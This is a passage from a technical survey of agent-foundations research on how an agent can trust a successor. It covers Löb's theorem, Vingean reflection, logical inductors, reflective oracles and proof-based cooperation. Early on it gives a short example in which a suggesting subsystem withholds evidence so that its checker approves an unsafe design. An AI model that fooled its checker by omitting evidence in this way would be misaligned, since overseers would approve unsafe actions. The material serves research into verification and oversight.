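Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extend their results to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows. For uncertain environments, where an agent weighs outcomes by probability, they offer only what they call a very crude extension and say the basic decision rule for such agents remains an open problem.

The main difficulty is that probable conclusions don't accumulate as proofs do. A valid proof stays valid whatever the agent learns afterwards. An untrusted part of the agent can therefore propose actions with proofs attached, and a simple, trusted part can check those proofs regardless of why they were chosen.

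That division fails for probabilities. Suppose the suggesting part presents ten true facts that together make a new furnace design 95% likely to be safe. An eleventh fact could lower that to 20%, and a part whose goal was to get the design approved would have a reason to leave it out. The checker can confirm that all ten facts are true and still approve a bad design. To avoid this, the checker would need information about how the suggesting part searched for evidence, or would have to do the search itself.

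### Vingean reflection

The furnace proof covers "every action" because the parent doesn't know which action the successor will take. If it did, it could try to prove that specific action safe and wouldn't need line 2. Fallenstein and Soares argue in *Vingean Reflection* (2015) that this ignorance is unavoidable if the successor is to be smarter than its parent. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and they call reasoning under this limit Vingean reflection. Vinge's Law is the related rule that an author can't write a character smarter than the author.

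Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't reliably predict its moves, or they would have been equally strong players. But they knew how it searched through possible sequences of moves, so they could justifiably believe that it was trying to win and was good at it.

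Somebody could in principle predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper, but that would amount to running Deep Blue by hand. The person would learn each move only by completing the search that the programmers had built the machine to do.

In the mathematics, the principle restricts how a parent may refer to its successor. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that the successor's observations, internal state and actions should appear only inside quantifiers, phrases such as "for every action". The parent may argue that every action the successor takes will have some property, but it may not base its approval on a claim that the successor will take a specific action at a specific time. All four lines of the furnace proof obey this restriction.

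The usual model of a rational agent, expected utility maximisation, doesn't obey the Vingean principle. The agent lists its options, works out the probability and value of each possible outcome, and chooses the option with the highest average value. If one option is to build a successor, the outcomes depend on what the successor will do. The standard theory assumes logical omniscience, so it takes for granted that the agent can work this out. For this reason, MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the paper, describes expected utility maximisation as unable to reflect the principle. It presents formal proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning about successors, while accepting that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs.

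### Was this the right problem to work on?

Real agents are uncertain, have limited computing power and act in a world that logic describes badly. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff accept this and say that their formalism is far from how a realistic AI would work. They defend it by analogy with a program that plays perfect chess using infinite computing power. Knowing how to write that program doesn't tell anyone how to build Deep Blue, but a person who can't describe it has misunderstood the game. Soares and Fallenstein support the analogy with history. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon published an account of chess as a search through a tree of possible moves, which resolved that confusion long before anyone built a strong chess machine.

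The analogy shows that an idealised problem can be useful, but not that this one is. In the discussion of the paper's draft, one commenter asked why a self-improving AI should resemble a theorem prover any more than it resembles the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own weights. The commenter suggested that there might be 10^10 equally plausible models, so work on any one of them would probably be wasted. The reply was that a paper on how an economy could build another economy while preserving its basic values would also be a welcome start. A precise model at least lets researchers say exactly what it can't do, as with the failure of the division between suggesting and checking. This is a good defence of the paper as a first step, but it gives less reason to expect that later steps should also use proofs.

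Christiano later questioned whether anyone needed to solve stable self-improvement in advance. An agent that pursues its goals competently has reason to want a successor that shares them. By the time it can design such a successor, it may understand the problem better than its programmers did. The programmers would then only need to get the first agent right.

Soares and Fallenstein accept that people could delegate some of the work to early advanced systems, if they could trust the research those systems did. But they think it risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what it is. An agent that judges successors badly is a poor choice to work out how to judge them, and its mistakes may be hard to notice. The disagreement depends largely on whether an agent could be competent at most things and still judge successors badly. The Löbian obstacle doesn't show that it could,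 because a furnace controller that can't prove its successor safe just refuses to hand over control, which is inconvenient but harmless.

Another objection is that a proof about the physical world never gives certainty. To prove that an action keeps the furnace below 900 degrees, the agent needs premises about sensors, fuel and metal, which it knows only with some probability. If the premises are 99% likely to be true, even a flawless proof can't make the agent more than 99% sure on that basis. So it may seem odd to insist on proof for the last step when the earlier ones are uncertain.

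Yudkowsky and Herreshoff partly answer this by limiting their claim to some kinds of change, at some stages of development, to code on a computer chip, which is a nearly deterministic environment. They also want to avoid adding a separate risk of catastrophe with every change. If a shared premise such as "the chip works as described" is false, it was false from the start, so a thousand proofs that rely on it don't add a thousand independent risks. This reply works for a claim such as "the new code has the same goal as the old code", but much less well for the claim in their formal model, that an action achieves a goal in the world.

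### Whether the theorem is about trust

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* makes a more basic objection. In the 2013 paper, trusting another agent means formally proving that its conclusions will be true. The essay points out that an agent must already believe its own logic is sound, or it couldn't confidently act on anything it proved. This belief is metalogical, meaning that it is about the logic and isn't a theorem inside it. Since it makes no difference who finds a proof, an agent that expects the conclusions of its own proofs to hold should expect the same of a successor's proofs in the same logic. According to the essay, this immediately removes the obstacle.

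The obstacle applies only to proofs that the successor hasn't found yet. The argument is right about any proof the agent actually receives, but the parent could already check such a proof itself and adopt the conclusion. To approve the successor because it believes T is sound, the parent has to use that belief as a premise. It is then acting on T plus the soundness of T, which is T₁. A successor with the same belief also acts on T₁, but the parent's belief covers only T, so the chain of theories recurs.

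The parent can avoid the Löbian obstacle by no longer requiring a proof that the handover is safe. It might expect T's conclusions to hold because they always have, and be ready to revise T if they fail. People trust arithmetic in much the same way, and Löb's theorem rarely makes them doubt it. The theorem is therefore an obstacle only if trust requires proof, but a parent that relies on well-supported confidence instead loses the guarantee that made proof attractive.

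### Changing the logic

A different response keeps formal reasoning but changes the rules that □ obeys. In logics of knowledge and belief, □φ means "the agent knows φ" or "the agent believes φ". A standard logic of belief includes an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. It also includes positive introspection, □φ → □□φ, which means that if the agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ. If the language also allows sentences that refer to themselves, Löb's theorem can be proved, and these axioms lead to a contradiction. Löb-safe logics, proposed in 2024, are logics of knowledge and belief that avoid this contradiction.

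The proof of Löb's theorem shows what such a logic must give up. Unless it bans the self-referring sentence, it has to drop at least one of the three facts about □ that the proof uses. Each has an intuitive meaning when □ stands for belief:

| Rule given up | What the agent may then fail to do |
|---|---|
| If φ is a theorem, so is □φ | Believe a theorem of its own logic |
| □(φ → ψ) and □φ give □ψ | Believe what follows from its beliefs |
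| □φ → □□φ | Believe that it holds a belief it does hold |

Dropping the third rule from a logic of belief would hamper an agent that is deciding whether to trust its later self, because the agent has to reason about its own beliefs. Otherwise, the third rule looks like the least harmful one to drop, since people often have beliefs they haven't noticed.

Dropping introspection isn't enough for a logic of knowledge, where □φ → φ holds for every φ because nobody can know something false. The sentence "the agent does not know this sentence" still leads to a contradiction. If the agent knew it, it would be true, and so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore doesn't know it, which is what the sentence says, so the logic has proved the sentence. By the first rule, the agent then knows it. This argument doesn't use the other two rules, so a logic of knowledge that allows such sentences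 must weaken either the first rule or the principle that whatever is known is true.

### The move away from proof

When Abram Demski later returned to the tiling problem, he dropped the requirement of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) attributes this choice to the serious obstacles that Löb's theorem created for agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion. It credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that these obstacles don't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Löb's proof needs the full implication from □φ to φ as a premise, and an agent that is only 99% confident in its successor's conclusions hasn't asserted that implication.

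Armstrong had removed an objection but, as Demski and colleagues note, he gave no positive tiling result, so he had not shown that probabilistic agents would approve successors like themselves. His observation also requires an agent that can assign sensible probabilities to statements it cannot prove, and in 2013 nobody had a satisfactory method for doing that.

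## Probabilities for unproved statements, 2013 to 2016

An agent that trusts its later self on the basis of probabilities has to reason about its own probabilities, and self-reference causes trouble there just as it does with proofs. In a 2013 draft of *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way around part of this trouble. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truth. A formal language may contain a symbol P for the probabilities an agent gives to its sentences, including sentences about P, even if it can't contain a symbol for "true".

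### A sentence about its own probability

Suppose an agent knows all its own probabilities exactly. Gödel's methods give a sentence G that is true if and only if the agent's probability P(G) is less than 0.3.

- If P(G) is less than 0.3, the agent is certain of that. It is therefore certain of G, so P(G) is 1.
- If P(G) is 0.3 or more, the agent is certain of that too. It is therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) is 0.

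Both cases contradict themselves, so no agent can have this kind of self-knowledge.

Christiano and his co-authors removed the contradiction by allowing an arbitrarily small error. Their rule is that if a < P(φ) < b, then the agent gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b". P(G) can now be exactly 0.3. The agent is certain that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and within any narrower range around 0.3, but it never finds out whether P(G) is below 0.3, and gives that a probability of 30%. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, an online announcement of the result, compared this to ordinary programming, where nobody relies on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

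The proof that such probabilities exist uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It maps each coherent assignment P to the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b". The theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set, as required, but gives no way to find it. A coherent assignment must also give probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic, and no program can compute such an assignment. The result therefore shows only that an agent could have almost perfect knowledge of its own probabilities without contradiction.

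Satisfying these conditions also isn't enough for good decisions. One commenter on the announcement imagined a choice between a sure payoff of 5 and a gamble that pays 10 unless a sentence H is true. H means "P(H) is less than 0.1", so its probability is 0.1 and the gamble is worth 9 on average. But a probability assignment can satisfy all the conditions and still be certain that the agent will take the 5. The conditions barely restrict what the agent believes would follow from an action it is certain not to take. It may therefore believe that H would probably be true if it gambled, so it values the gamble at less than 5 and takes the sure payoff, as predicted.

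### Sentences as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues dropped the requirement that probabilities be coherent on any particular day. Their logical inductor is a program that assigns prices to sentences and revises them daily. A share in φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70%. Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day *n*.

The market receives a slow stream of proved theorems. In the standard example, the stream on day *n* contains everything that PA can prove in at most *n* characters. The result of a long computation may not appear in the stream for a very long time.

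Traders are programs that try to profit from the prices. On day *n*, a trader must compute its orders within a number of steps polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³. The orders can depend on past and current prices but must change continuously as those prices change, so a trader can't jump from buying a share when the price is below 50 cents to selling one when it reaches 50.

Many of the sentences a trader holds will not yet be proved or disproved. To value the trader's holdings, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, over all days and all such labellings, never falls below some fixed limit but can rise without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

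For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears in the stream on day 10, the trader has risked no more than five dollars, and it gains 50 cents every day after that. Traders can also profit from sentences that the axioms never settle. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. If φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30, ten shares of each cost five dollars in total and are worth at least ten dollars.

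The logical induction criterion is a weaker version of the old requirement that a rational person never accept a sure loss. A logical inductor may make such mistakes any finite number of times, for example by selling a contract on a true statement, which will pay $1, for 75 cents. It fails the criterion only if a trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profit from these mistakes while risking a limited amount.

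### Betting on the outputs of a slow program

In one example, Garrabrant and colleagues consider a program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no single proof covers all inputs. Let φₙ be the statement "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*". Running the program on *n* proves φₙ, but this takes longer as *n* grows.

Suppose, for illustration, that the proof of φₙ arrives on day 3*n*. A trader with at most one share at a time buys φₙ on day *n* if the price is below 95 cents. It keeps the share until the proof arrives, when the share becomes worth a dollar, and then looks for another one to buy. Its record might look like this:

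| Day | Statement offered | Price | Proof arrives | Total profit after proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | φ₁ | 60 cents | Day 3 | 40 cents |
| 3 | φ₃ | 70 cents | Day 9 | 70 cents |
| 9 | φ₉ | 85 cents | Day 27 | 85 cents |
| 27 | φ₂₇ | 94 cents | Day 81 | 91 cents |
| 81 | φ₈₁ | 98 cents | Day 243 | No purchase |

If the price of each new statement had stayed at 60 cents, the trader would have gained 40 cents every time without ever having more than 60 cents at stake. That would be exploitation, so in a logical inductor the price can't stay there. By day 81 the market in this example gives φ₈₁ a probability of 98%, 162 days before the proof. The trader doesn't understand the program at all and just bets that the pattern will continue. (A real trader would have to reduce its purchases gradually near 95 cents, because its orders must be continuous.)

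### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm simulates the traders and looks for prices at which, taken together, they have almost nothing to gain. It works as follows.

1. It lists all the polynomial-time traders. No general method can tell whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial and stops a program when it has used its allowance of steps.
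2. For each trader and each whole number *b*, it makes a copy of the trader whose orders it scales down so that the copy can never lose more than *b* dollars.
3. It combines all the copies into one large trader, called the trading firm. Trader number *k* joins on day *k*, and its copy with a limit of *b* dollars has a weight of 2^(−*k*−*b*).
4. On day *n* it searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

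Such prices always exist because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices. Suppose the price of each share rises by the amount the firm wants to buy and falls by the amount it wants to sell, but stays between zero and one dollar. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of prices doesn't change under this adjustment. At those prices the firm buys only shares that already cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit. The algorithm finds prices close enough to these by trying one set after another.

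Over all days, the firm gains less than one dollar. The copies' weighted losses can't total more than two dollars, because each copy's losses are limited. A copy could keep winning forever only if other copies kept losing to it, and those would run out of money. In the example above, the price of new statements can stay at 60 cents only while other traders can still afford to bet against the pattern.

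Continuity also deals with sentences like G. Suppose a sentence means "my price today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, the trader would trade at every price. With continuous orders, the trader must stop trading at some price very close to 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if each sentence in a sequence means "my price on day *n* is below *p*", its price on day *n* tends to *p*. This resembles the 2013 solution, but here a program can compute the prices.

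### Learning about other programs

Provability induction is the theorem that matters most for predicting other programs. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a sequence of theorems, and suppose that a program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in *n*. Then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1 as *n* increases. If the sentences are instead all disprovable, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 0.

The sentences must be quick to write down, but their proofs can be arbitrarily long. Suppose an agent meets a series of opponents that all cooperate, but only after calculations far too long for the agent to run. If their code is easy to generate, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day *n* to "opponent *n* cooperates" tends to 1. FairBot with a limited proof search would defect against any opponent whose cooperation took too long a proof for it to find.

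A similar theorem covers programs that may never stop. If every program in such a sequence halts, the day-*n* price of "program *n* halts" tends to 1. If none of them halts, there may be no proof of this, and the price may then stay above zero. However, for any computable function *f*, the price of "program *n* halts within *f*(*n*) steps" tends to 0. A logical inductor can therefore assign a probability near 0 to a program halting within a computable time bound, while assigning a higher probability to its halting eventually.

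Often no pattern determines the exact output. In the example with outputs 0, 1 and 2, the day-*n* prices of the three possible outputs for input *n* still add up to a total that approaches one dollar as *n* grows. If the program outputs 0 a third of the time, and the traders have no strategy for picking out inputs where 0 is more or less common, the price of "the output is 0" approaches a third of a dollar.

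### Trusting its own later prices

PA can't prove its own consistency, but a logical inductor that learns from PA's theorems can become confident that no proof of limited length reaches a contradiction. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day *n* to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols" tends to 1 as *n* increases. Its probability for the unrestricted sentence "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

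Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, also claim that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". Two theorems from the 2016 paper make this precise. Both compare day *n* with a later day *m* = *f*(*n*), where a program can compute *f*(*n*) in time polynomial in *f*(*n*). They use Eₙ(X), the market's expected value on day *n* of a quantity X between 0 and 1. Eₙ(X) is the average price of the *n* sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/*n*", ..., "X > (*n* − 1)/*n*".

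The theorem on expected future expectations concerns any sequence of quantities X₁, X₂, … whose definitions a program can write down in polynomial time:

Eₙ(Xₙ) − Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ)") tends to 0.

The market's current expected values and probabilities tend to match what it expects them to be later. If the market predicts that a sentence now at 40 cents will be at 90 cents next month, the price should already be about 90 cents. Prices can still change a lot, but the market can't systematically predict the direction of the change.

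The self-trust theorem concerns what the market would believe today if it learned that a later price would be high. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a sequence of sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time. Let pₙ be a threshold, which can depend continuously on prices up to day *n*, and let δₙ be a small positive margin that a program can compute in polynomial time. Define Hₙ as 0 if the later price Pₘ(φₙ) is at most pₙ, and as 1 if it exceeds pₙ by δₙ or more, with a steady rise in between. Write [φₙ] for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

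Eₙ([φₙ] × Hₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(Hₙ) − εₙ,

where the error εₙ tends to 0. Roughly, given that the price of φₙ will later exceed 95 cents, today's market gives φₙ a probability of at least about 95%, even if it currently considers φₙ unlikely.

Hₙ must rise gradually because of paradoxical sentences. Suppose φₙ means "the price of φₙ on day *m* will be below 50 cents". Then φₙ is false whenever that price is 50 cents or more, and today's prices should reflect this. With a sharp threshold, the theorem would require treating the later price as reliable anyway.

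The Löbian obstacle prevents a theorem-proving agent from making the corresponding general claim, that whatever it later proves will be true. A logical inductor avoids the obstacle by allowing an error that disappears only in the limit. If the later price is very unlikely to exceed pₙ, both sides of the inequality are close to zero and the error can be larger than both, so the theorem gives little assurance about rare events. The theorem also covers only the later prices of the same market. A successor may be a different program, and it takes actions, so tiling for logical inductors needs further results.

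### What the theorems leave open

None of these theorems gives a day by which the prices will be good, and no computable rule can. Suppose a program took any sentence φ and any error margin, and returned a day after which the price of φ would stay within that margin of one dollar if φ was a theorem. We could then decide whether any φ was a theorem by running two searches at once. The first would look for a proof of φ. The second would look, across all margins, for a price that was still too low after the day the program returned, which would show that φ wasn't a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below one dollar, so one of the searches would always succeed. But no program can decide, for every sentence, whether PA proves it.

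The proof that the algorithm works also allows a huge number of mistakes. Because the firm gains less than one dollar and the copies' weighted losses are at most two, trader *k* with a loss limit of *b* dollars can win up to about 3 × 2^(*k*+*b*) dollars. For trader 100 with a limit of one dollar, that is about 8 × 10^30 dollars. If it gained 40 cents each time, as in the example, it could win about 2 × 10^31 times before the bound required prices to improve. Prices may improve much sooner, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

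The theorems also give no guarantee about a single program on a particular day. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, someone could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still be a logical inductor, and the same is true of any finite number of days. The theorems only cover sufficiently late members of an infinite sequence, so an agent about to play one game against one program cannot use them to tell whether today's price for "this opponent cooperates" is reliable. The price of that sentence will eventually become correct if the stream proves or disproves it, but the agent could then read the answer from the stream.

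The algorithm also needs far too much computation to be practical. To test a set of prices, it checks the firm's profit under every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false. With 100 sentences there are 2^100 labellings, around 10^30, and the algorithm may have to test a vast number of price sets. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors aren't intended for practical use, and compare them to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. No computer can carry out that theory in full, but many practical methods that combine predictions from several models use the same basic idea. The algorithm also has no method for deciding which questions are worth thinking about, and an agent with a deadline would need one.

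### A program that fails on one input

Suppose a furnace controller behaves safely on every input except one 24-digit number, N. Let φₙ be "the controller behaves safely on input *n*". Every φₙ except φ_N is a theorem. One exception does not change a limit, so the price of φₙ on day *n* still tends to one dollar.

On day N the price of the false statement φ_N could be 99 cents. A trader that had identified N could gain 99 cents on each share it sold that day, but this profit would be limited, and exploitation requires unlimited profit over time. A trader that bought every φₙ would lose 99 cents on N and could more than recover the loss on other statements. So the no-exploitation criterion doesn't prevent a high price on the input where the controller fails.

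The price can even be wrong infinitely often. Suppose the controller fails on infinitely many inputs, but failures become rarer and no strategy available to the traders can pick out inputs where they remain common. The theorem about apparently random outputs then implies that the price of φₙ tends to one dollar, including on the inputs where the controller fails. This is correct as an estimate for a typical input, but the average is irrelevant to somebody who knows a bad input and can use it every time.

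One might instead look at the price of the general statement "the controller behaves safely on every input". If the controller fails on some input, the price eventually falls to zero, but it may be high until the stream contains a proof of the failure. If the controller is safe on every input but PA can't prove it, the price never settles at one dollar. A price of 97 cents is compatible with both cases. A proof of the general statement would rule out a failure, as long as the axioms and the model of the controller were correct.

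FairBot also can't simply require a high probability instead of a proof. Two statements may each have a probability above a threshold while a conclusion that needs both falls below it, so Löb's proof no longer works without changes.

### Reflective oracles

Logical inductors learn about other programs slowly, from proofs and patterns. Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, require a much stronger assumption. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer in general. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", where the program may consult the same oracle.

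The definition avoids a paradox by letting the oracle answer at random when the probability is exactly *p*. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong, because the program would always output 1. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so either answer is allowed. As with the sentence G, uncertainty exactly at the threshold makes a consistent answer possible.

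Two agents with access to a reflective oracle can each ask it what the other will do, even though the other is asking the same about them. They don't have to simulate each other, which would lead to an endless regress. But no program can implement the oracle, because it would have to tell programs that output 1 from programs that output 0 without waiting for them to finish. A computer could in principle run a logical inductor, though it would take impractically long.

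### Embedded agents in 2025

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Google, use reflective oracles in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* to describe ideal agents that learn to predict one another. The paper extends AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment, whereas the new agents consider whole universes that contain them and predict their own actions as well as their observations.

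These agents' predictions can become accurate only if the true universe is among the possibilities they consider, a condition known as a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when the universe contains other agents of the same kind. An agent that weighs every computable universe is not itself computable, so it doesn't consider universes with two such agents. Reflective oracles solve this by extending the possibilities to universes whose programs can consult the oracle. The agents are programs of that type, so they can now consider universes that contain them. Meulemans and colleagues show that the agents can then predict each other consistently, with each taking into account that the other is predicting it.

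The agents don't need to read each other's source code. Two similar agents take less information to describe together than two unrelated ones, so an agent that favours simple universes gives extra weight to universes where other agents resemble it. Its own choice then becomes evidence about theirs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, suppose an agent believes its opponent will cooperate with probability 0.9 if the agent cooperates and 0.2 if the agent defects. The agent expects 1.8 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates.

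This calculation relies on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects, so it recommends defection, since one agent's choice doesn't affect the other's. When agents could read source code, the player had a different reason to cooperate, because the opponent's action depended on the program the player had submitted.

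Meulemans and colleagues also prove that, given a grain of truth, their agents come close to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent does the best it can according to its beliefs, including those about how similar the other agents are. This is weaker than a guarantee of cooperation. Two agents that always defect never observe what would happen if one of them cooperated, so they might never correct a false belief about it.

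The framework ignores limits on computation because it is meant to define an ideal. Meulemans and colleagues hope their agents might provide a "gold standard" for learning among several agents, as AIXI does for a single agent. Their solution to mutual prediction also depends on agents getting the oracle's answers without using any computation. If each agent instead had the same fixed number of steps, it could not fully simulate an opponent and still have time to choose its own action.

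## Cooperation without proof in theory, 2016 to 2026

An agent that has neither an oracle nor a proof can only predict its opponent imperfectly, and the payoffs determine how good the prediction has to be. If the opponent cooperates with probability *x* when the player's program cooperates and with probability *y* when it defects, the player should cooperate only if *x* − *y* exceeds one half, as with *p* and *q* earlier.

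| *x* | *y* | Average from cooperating | Average from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

Cooperation breaks even with defection when the opponent matches the player's action 75% of the time, so the player should cooperate with an opponent that matches 80% of the time and defect against one that matches 70% of the time. The opponent in the bottom row nearly always cooperates, but it ignores the player's code, so the player should still defect.

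The player may instead be unsure what kind of opponent it faces. If some opponents copy the player's action and the rest ignore it, *x* − *y* is the probability of facing a copier, because the other opponents add the same amount to *x* and *y*. The player should cooperate if the opponent is more likely than not to be a copier. FairBot's standard is far stricter, but a player using this rule will sometimes cooperate with a defector and get nothing.

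### When "provable" becomes "probable"

One way to relax FairBot is to have it cooperate whenever it assigns the opponent's cooperation a probability above, say, 90%. Every step but the last still works in the argument that two FairBots cooperate. If "both cooperate" has a probability above 90%, then so does each program's cooperation, so both programs cooperate. The last step fails because it relies on Löb's theorem, whose proof needs a rule that holds for proofs but not for probabilities.

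The rule is that if A is provable and "if A then B" is provable, then B is provable. To see why it fails, imagine 100 equally likely cases:

- In 80 cases, A and B are both true.
- In 10 cases, A is true and B is false.
- In 10 cases, A and B are both false.

A is true in 90 cases. "If A then B" is also true in 90, since it fails only when A is true and B is false. But B is true in only 80. Demski (2023) shows in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* that, in general, two premises with probabilities above *c* guarantee only that the conclusion's probability is above 2*c* − 1. This loss occurs at line 3 of Löb's proof. With a threshold of 90%, the proof can establish only that φ's probability is above 80%, but line 6 needs it to be above 90%.

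The probabilistic version of Löb's theorem is false. Suppose an agent gives its opponent's cooperation a probability of 1%. If it knows this, it is certain of the statement "if I gave cooperation more than 90%, the opponent would cooperate", because it knows the first half is false. It can therefore be certain of the conditional and still expect defection. If the condition were instead that the agent had a proof of cooperation, Löb's theorem would turn a proof of the conditional into a proof of cooperation. Demski's *Comparing Payor and Löb* (2025) makes the same point about trust in general, that someone can be confident their belief about a statement is accurate while thinking the statement is probably false. Because the theorem fails for probabilities, the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with them, but two FairBots also lose their reason to cooperate.

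### Two outcomes that confirm themselves

Without Löb's theorem, the programs' rules do not determine what they do. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it assigns a probability above 90% to the other's cooperation, and otherwise defects. If both start at 99%, both cooperate, and if both start at 1%, both defect. Both programs predict correctly in either case, so neither has made an error that more thought or data would correct.

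The outcome therefore depends on how the programs arrive at their probabilities. Suppose they play repeatedly, and after each game each program moves its probability a tenth of the way towards 100% if the other cooperated, or towards 0% if it defected. Two programs that start at 95% rise to 95.5% and keep cooperating. Two that start at 85% fall to 76.5% and never cooperate. If one starts at 95% and the other at 85%, the first cooperates and the second defects. Their probabilities then become 85.5% and 86.5%, and both defect in every later game.

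Better calibration can't solve this problem, since predictions are perfectly calibrated in both outcomes. The guarantees for logical inductors don't obviously help either, because they concern the accuracy of prices, and prices can be accurate in either outcome.

### Payor's lemma

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) presented a different route to cooperation, using a lemma by James Payor which states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. Löb's theorem reaches the same conclusion from the simpler assumption that PA proves □x → x.

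Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does cooperate. Under this reading, the lemma, which has a six-line proof, implies that a group cooperates if it would cooperate upon verifying its own trustworthiness.

1. x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
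2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 and the first two facts about □.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the assumption of the lemma.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 and the first fact.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Löb's proof needs the self-referring sentence Ψ and the third fact, that anything provable is provably provable, but Payor's proof uses neither. Critch counts about six lines of logic to prove cooperation this way, compared with about 18 for an argument that begins by proving Löb's theorem.

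Critch applies the lemma to a group of three agents. Each agent cooperates if it can prove the statement "if every one of us can prove that we all cooperate, then we all cooperate." The agents may use different proof systems, as long as each system extends PA. Here □ means "all three can prove". If all three find this proof, all three cooperate, which is the assumption at line 3. By the lemma, everyone cooperates.

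Readers of Critch's post noticed that the rule would make an agent cooperate, even with a defector, if the agent could prove "we will never all have a proof of cooperation." That proof would show that the first half of the conditional is false, which makes the conditional true. Commenters replied that this can't happen. Showing that some sentence has no proof would amount to showing that PA is consistent, which PA can't do if it is consistent.

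For agents that rely on proofs, Payor's lemma changes the argument for cooperation more than it changes their behaviour. By Löb's theorem, □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x, so an agent that checks Payor's condition cooperates in the same cases as one that searches directly for a proof that everyone cooperates. Payor's follow-up, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), describes five related designs, but he later added a note that they might be closer to using Löb's theorem than he had thought.

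### Payor's lemma with limited proofs

Nobody has yet published a finished version of the lemma for agents with limited proof searches. When asked about one, Critch said he thought a version with short, medium and long proofs was true, but that he hadn't worked out the calculations precisely.

Limits on proof length also bring back the rule's odd consequence, that an agent can cooperate with DefectBot. PA can still prove that a sentence has no proof of up to *k* characters. Suppose an agent meets DefectBot and looks for a proof of "if a proof of up to *k* characters shows that we both cooperate, then we both cooperate". If the agent can search long enough proofs, it will find one showing that the "if" part is false. This makes the whole statement true, so the agent will cooperate.

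A comment on Critch's post suggests a design that links the two proof lengths. The program tries *i* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to a limit. For each *i*, it looks for a proof of up to *i* characters that the opponent cooperates if the program's own cooperation has a proof of up to *i* + C characters. The constant C is meant to cover the extra length needed to turn the proof the program finds into a proof that the program cooperates.

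The program would cooperate with DefectBot only if it proved, in *i* characters, that its own cooperation has no proof within *i* + *C* characters. But finding that proof would make it cooperate, and a proof of its cooperation would then exist within *i* + *C* characters. The program would have proved something false, which is impossible in a sound system. It therefore never cooperates with DefectBot, so DefectBot can't exploit it.

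The design's weak point is the constant allowance C, which is almost certainly too small. To prove that the program cooperates, one must prove that a proof of *i* characters exists, and Critch expects that to take a longer proof as *i* grows. The comment's claim that the design works also lacks a full proof.

### The lemma with probabilities

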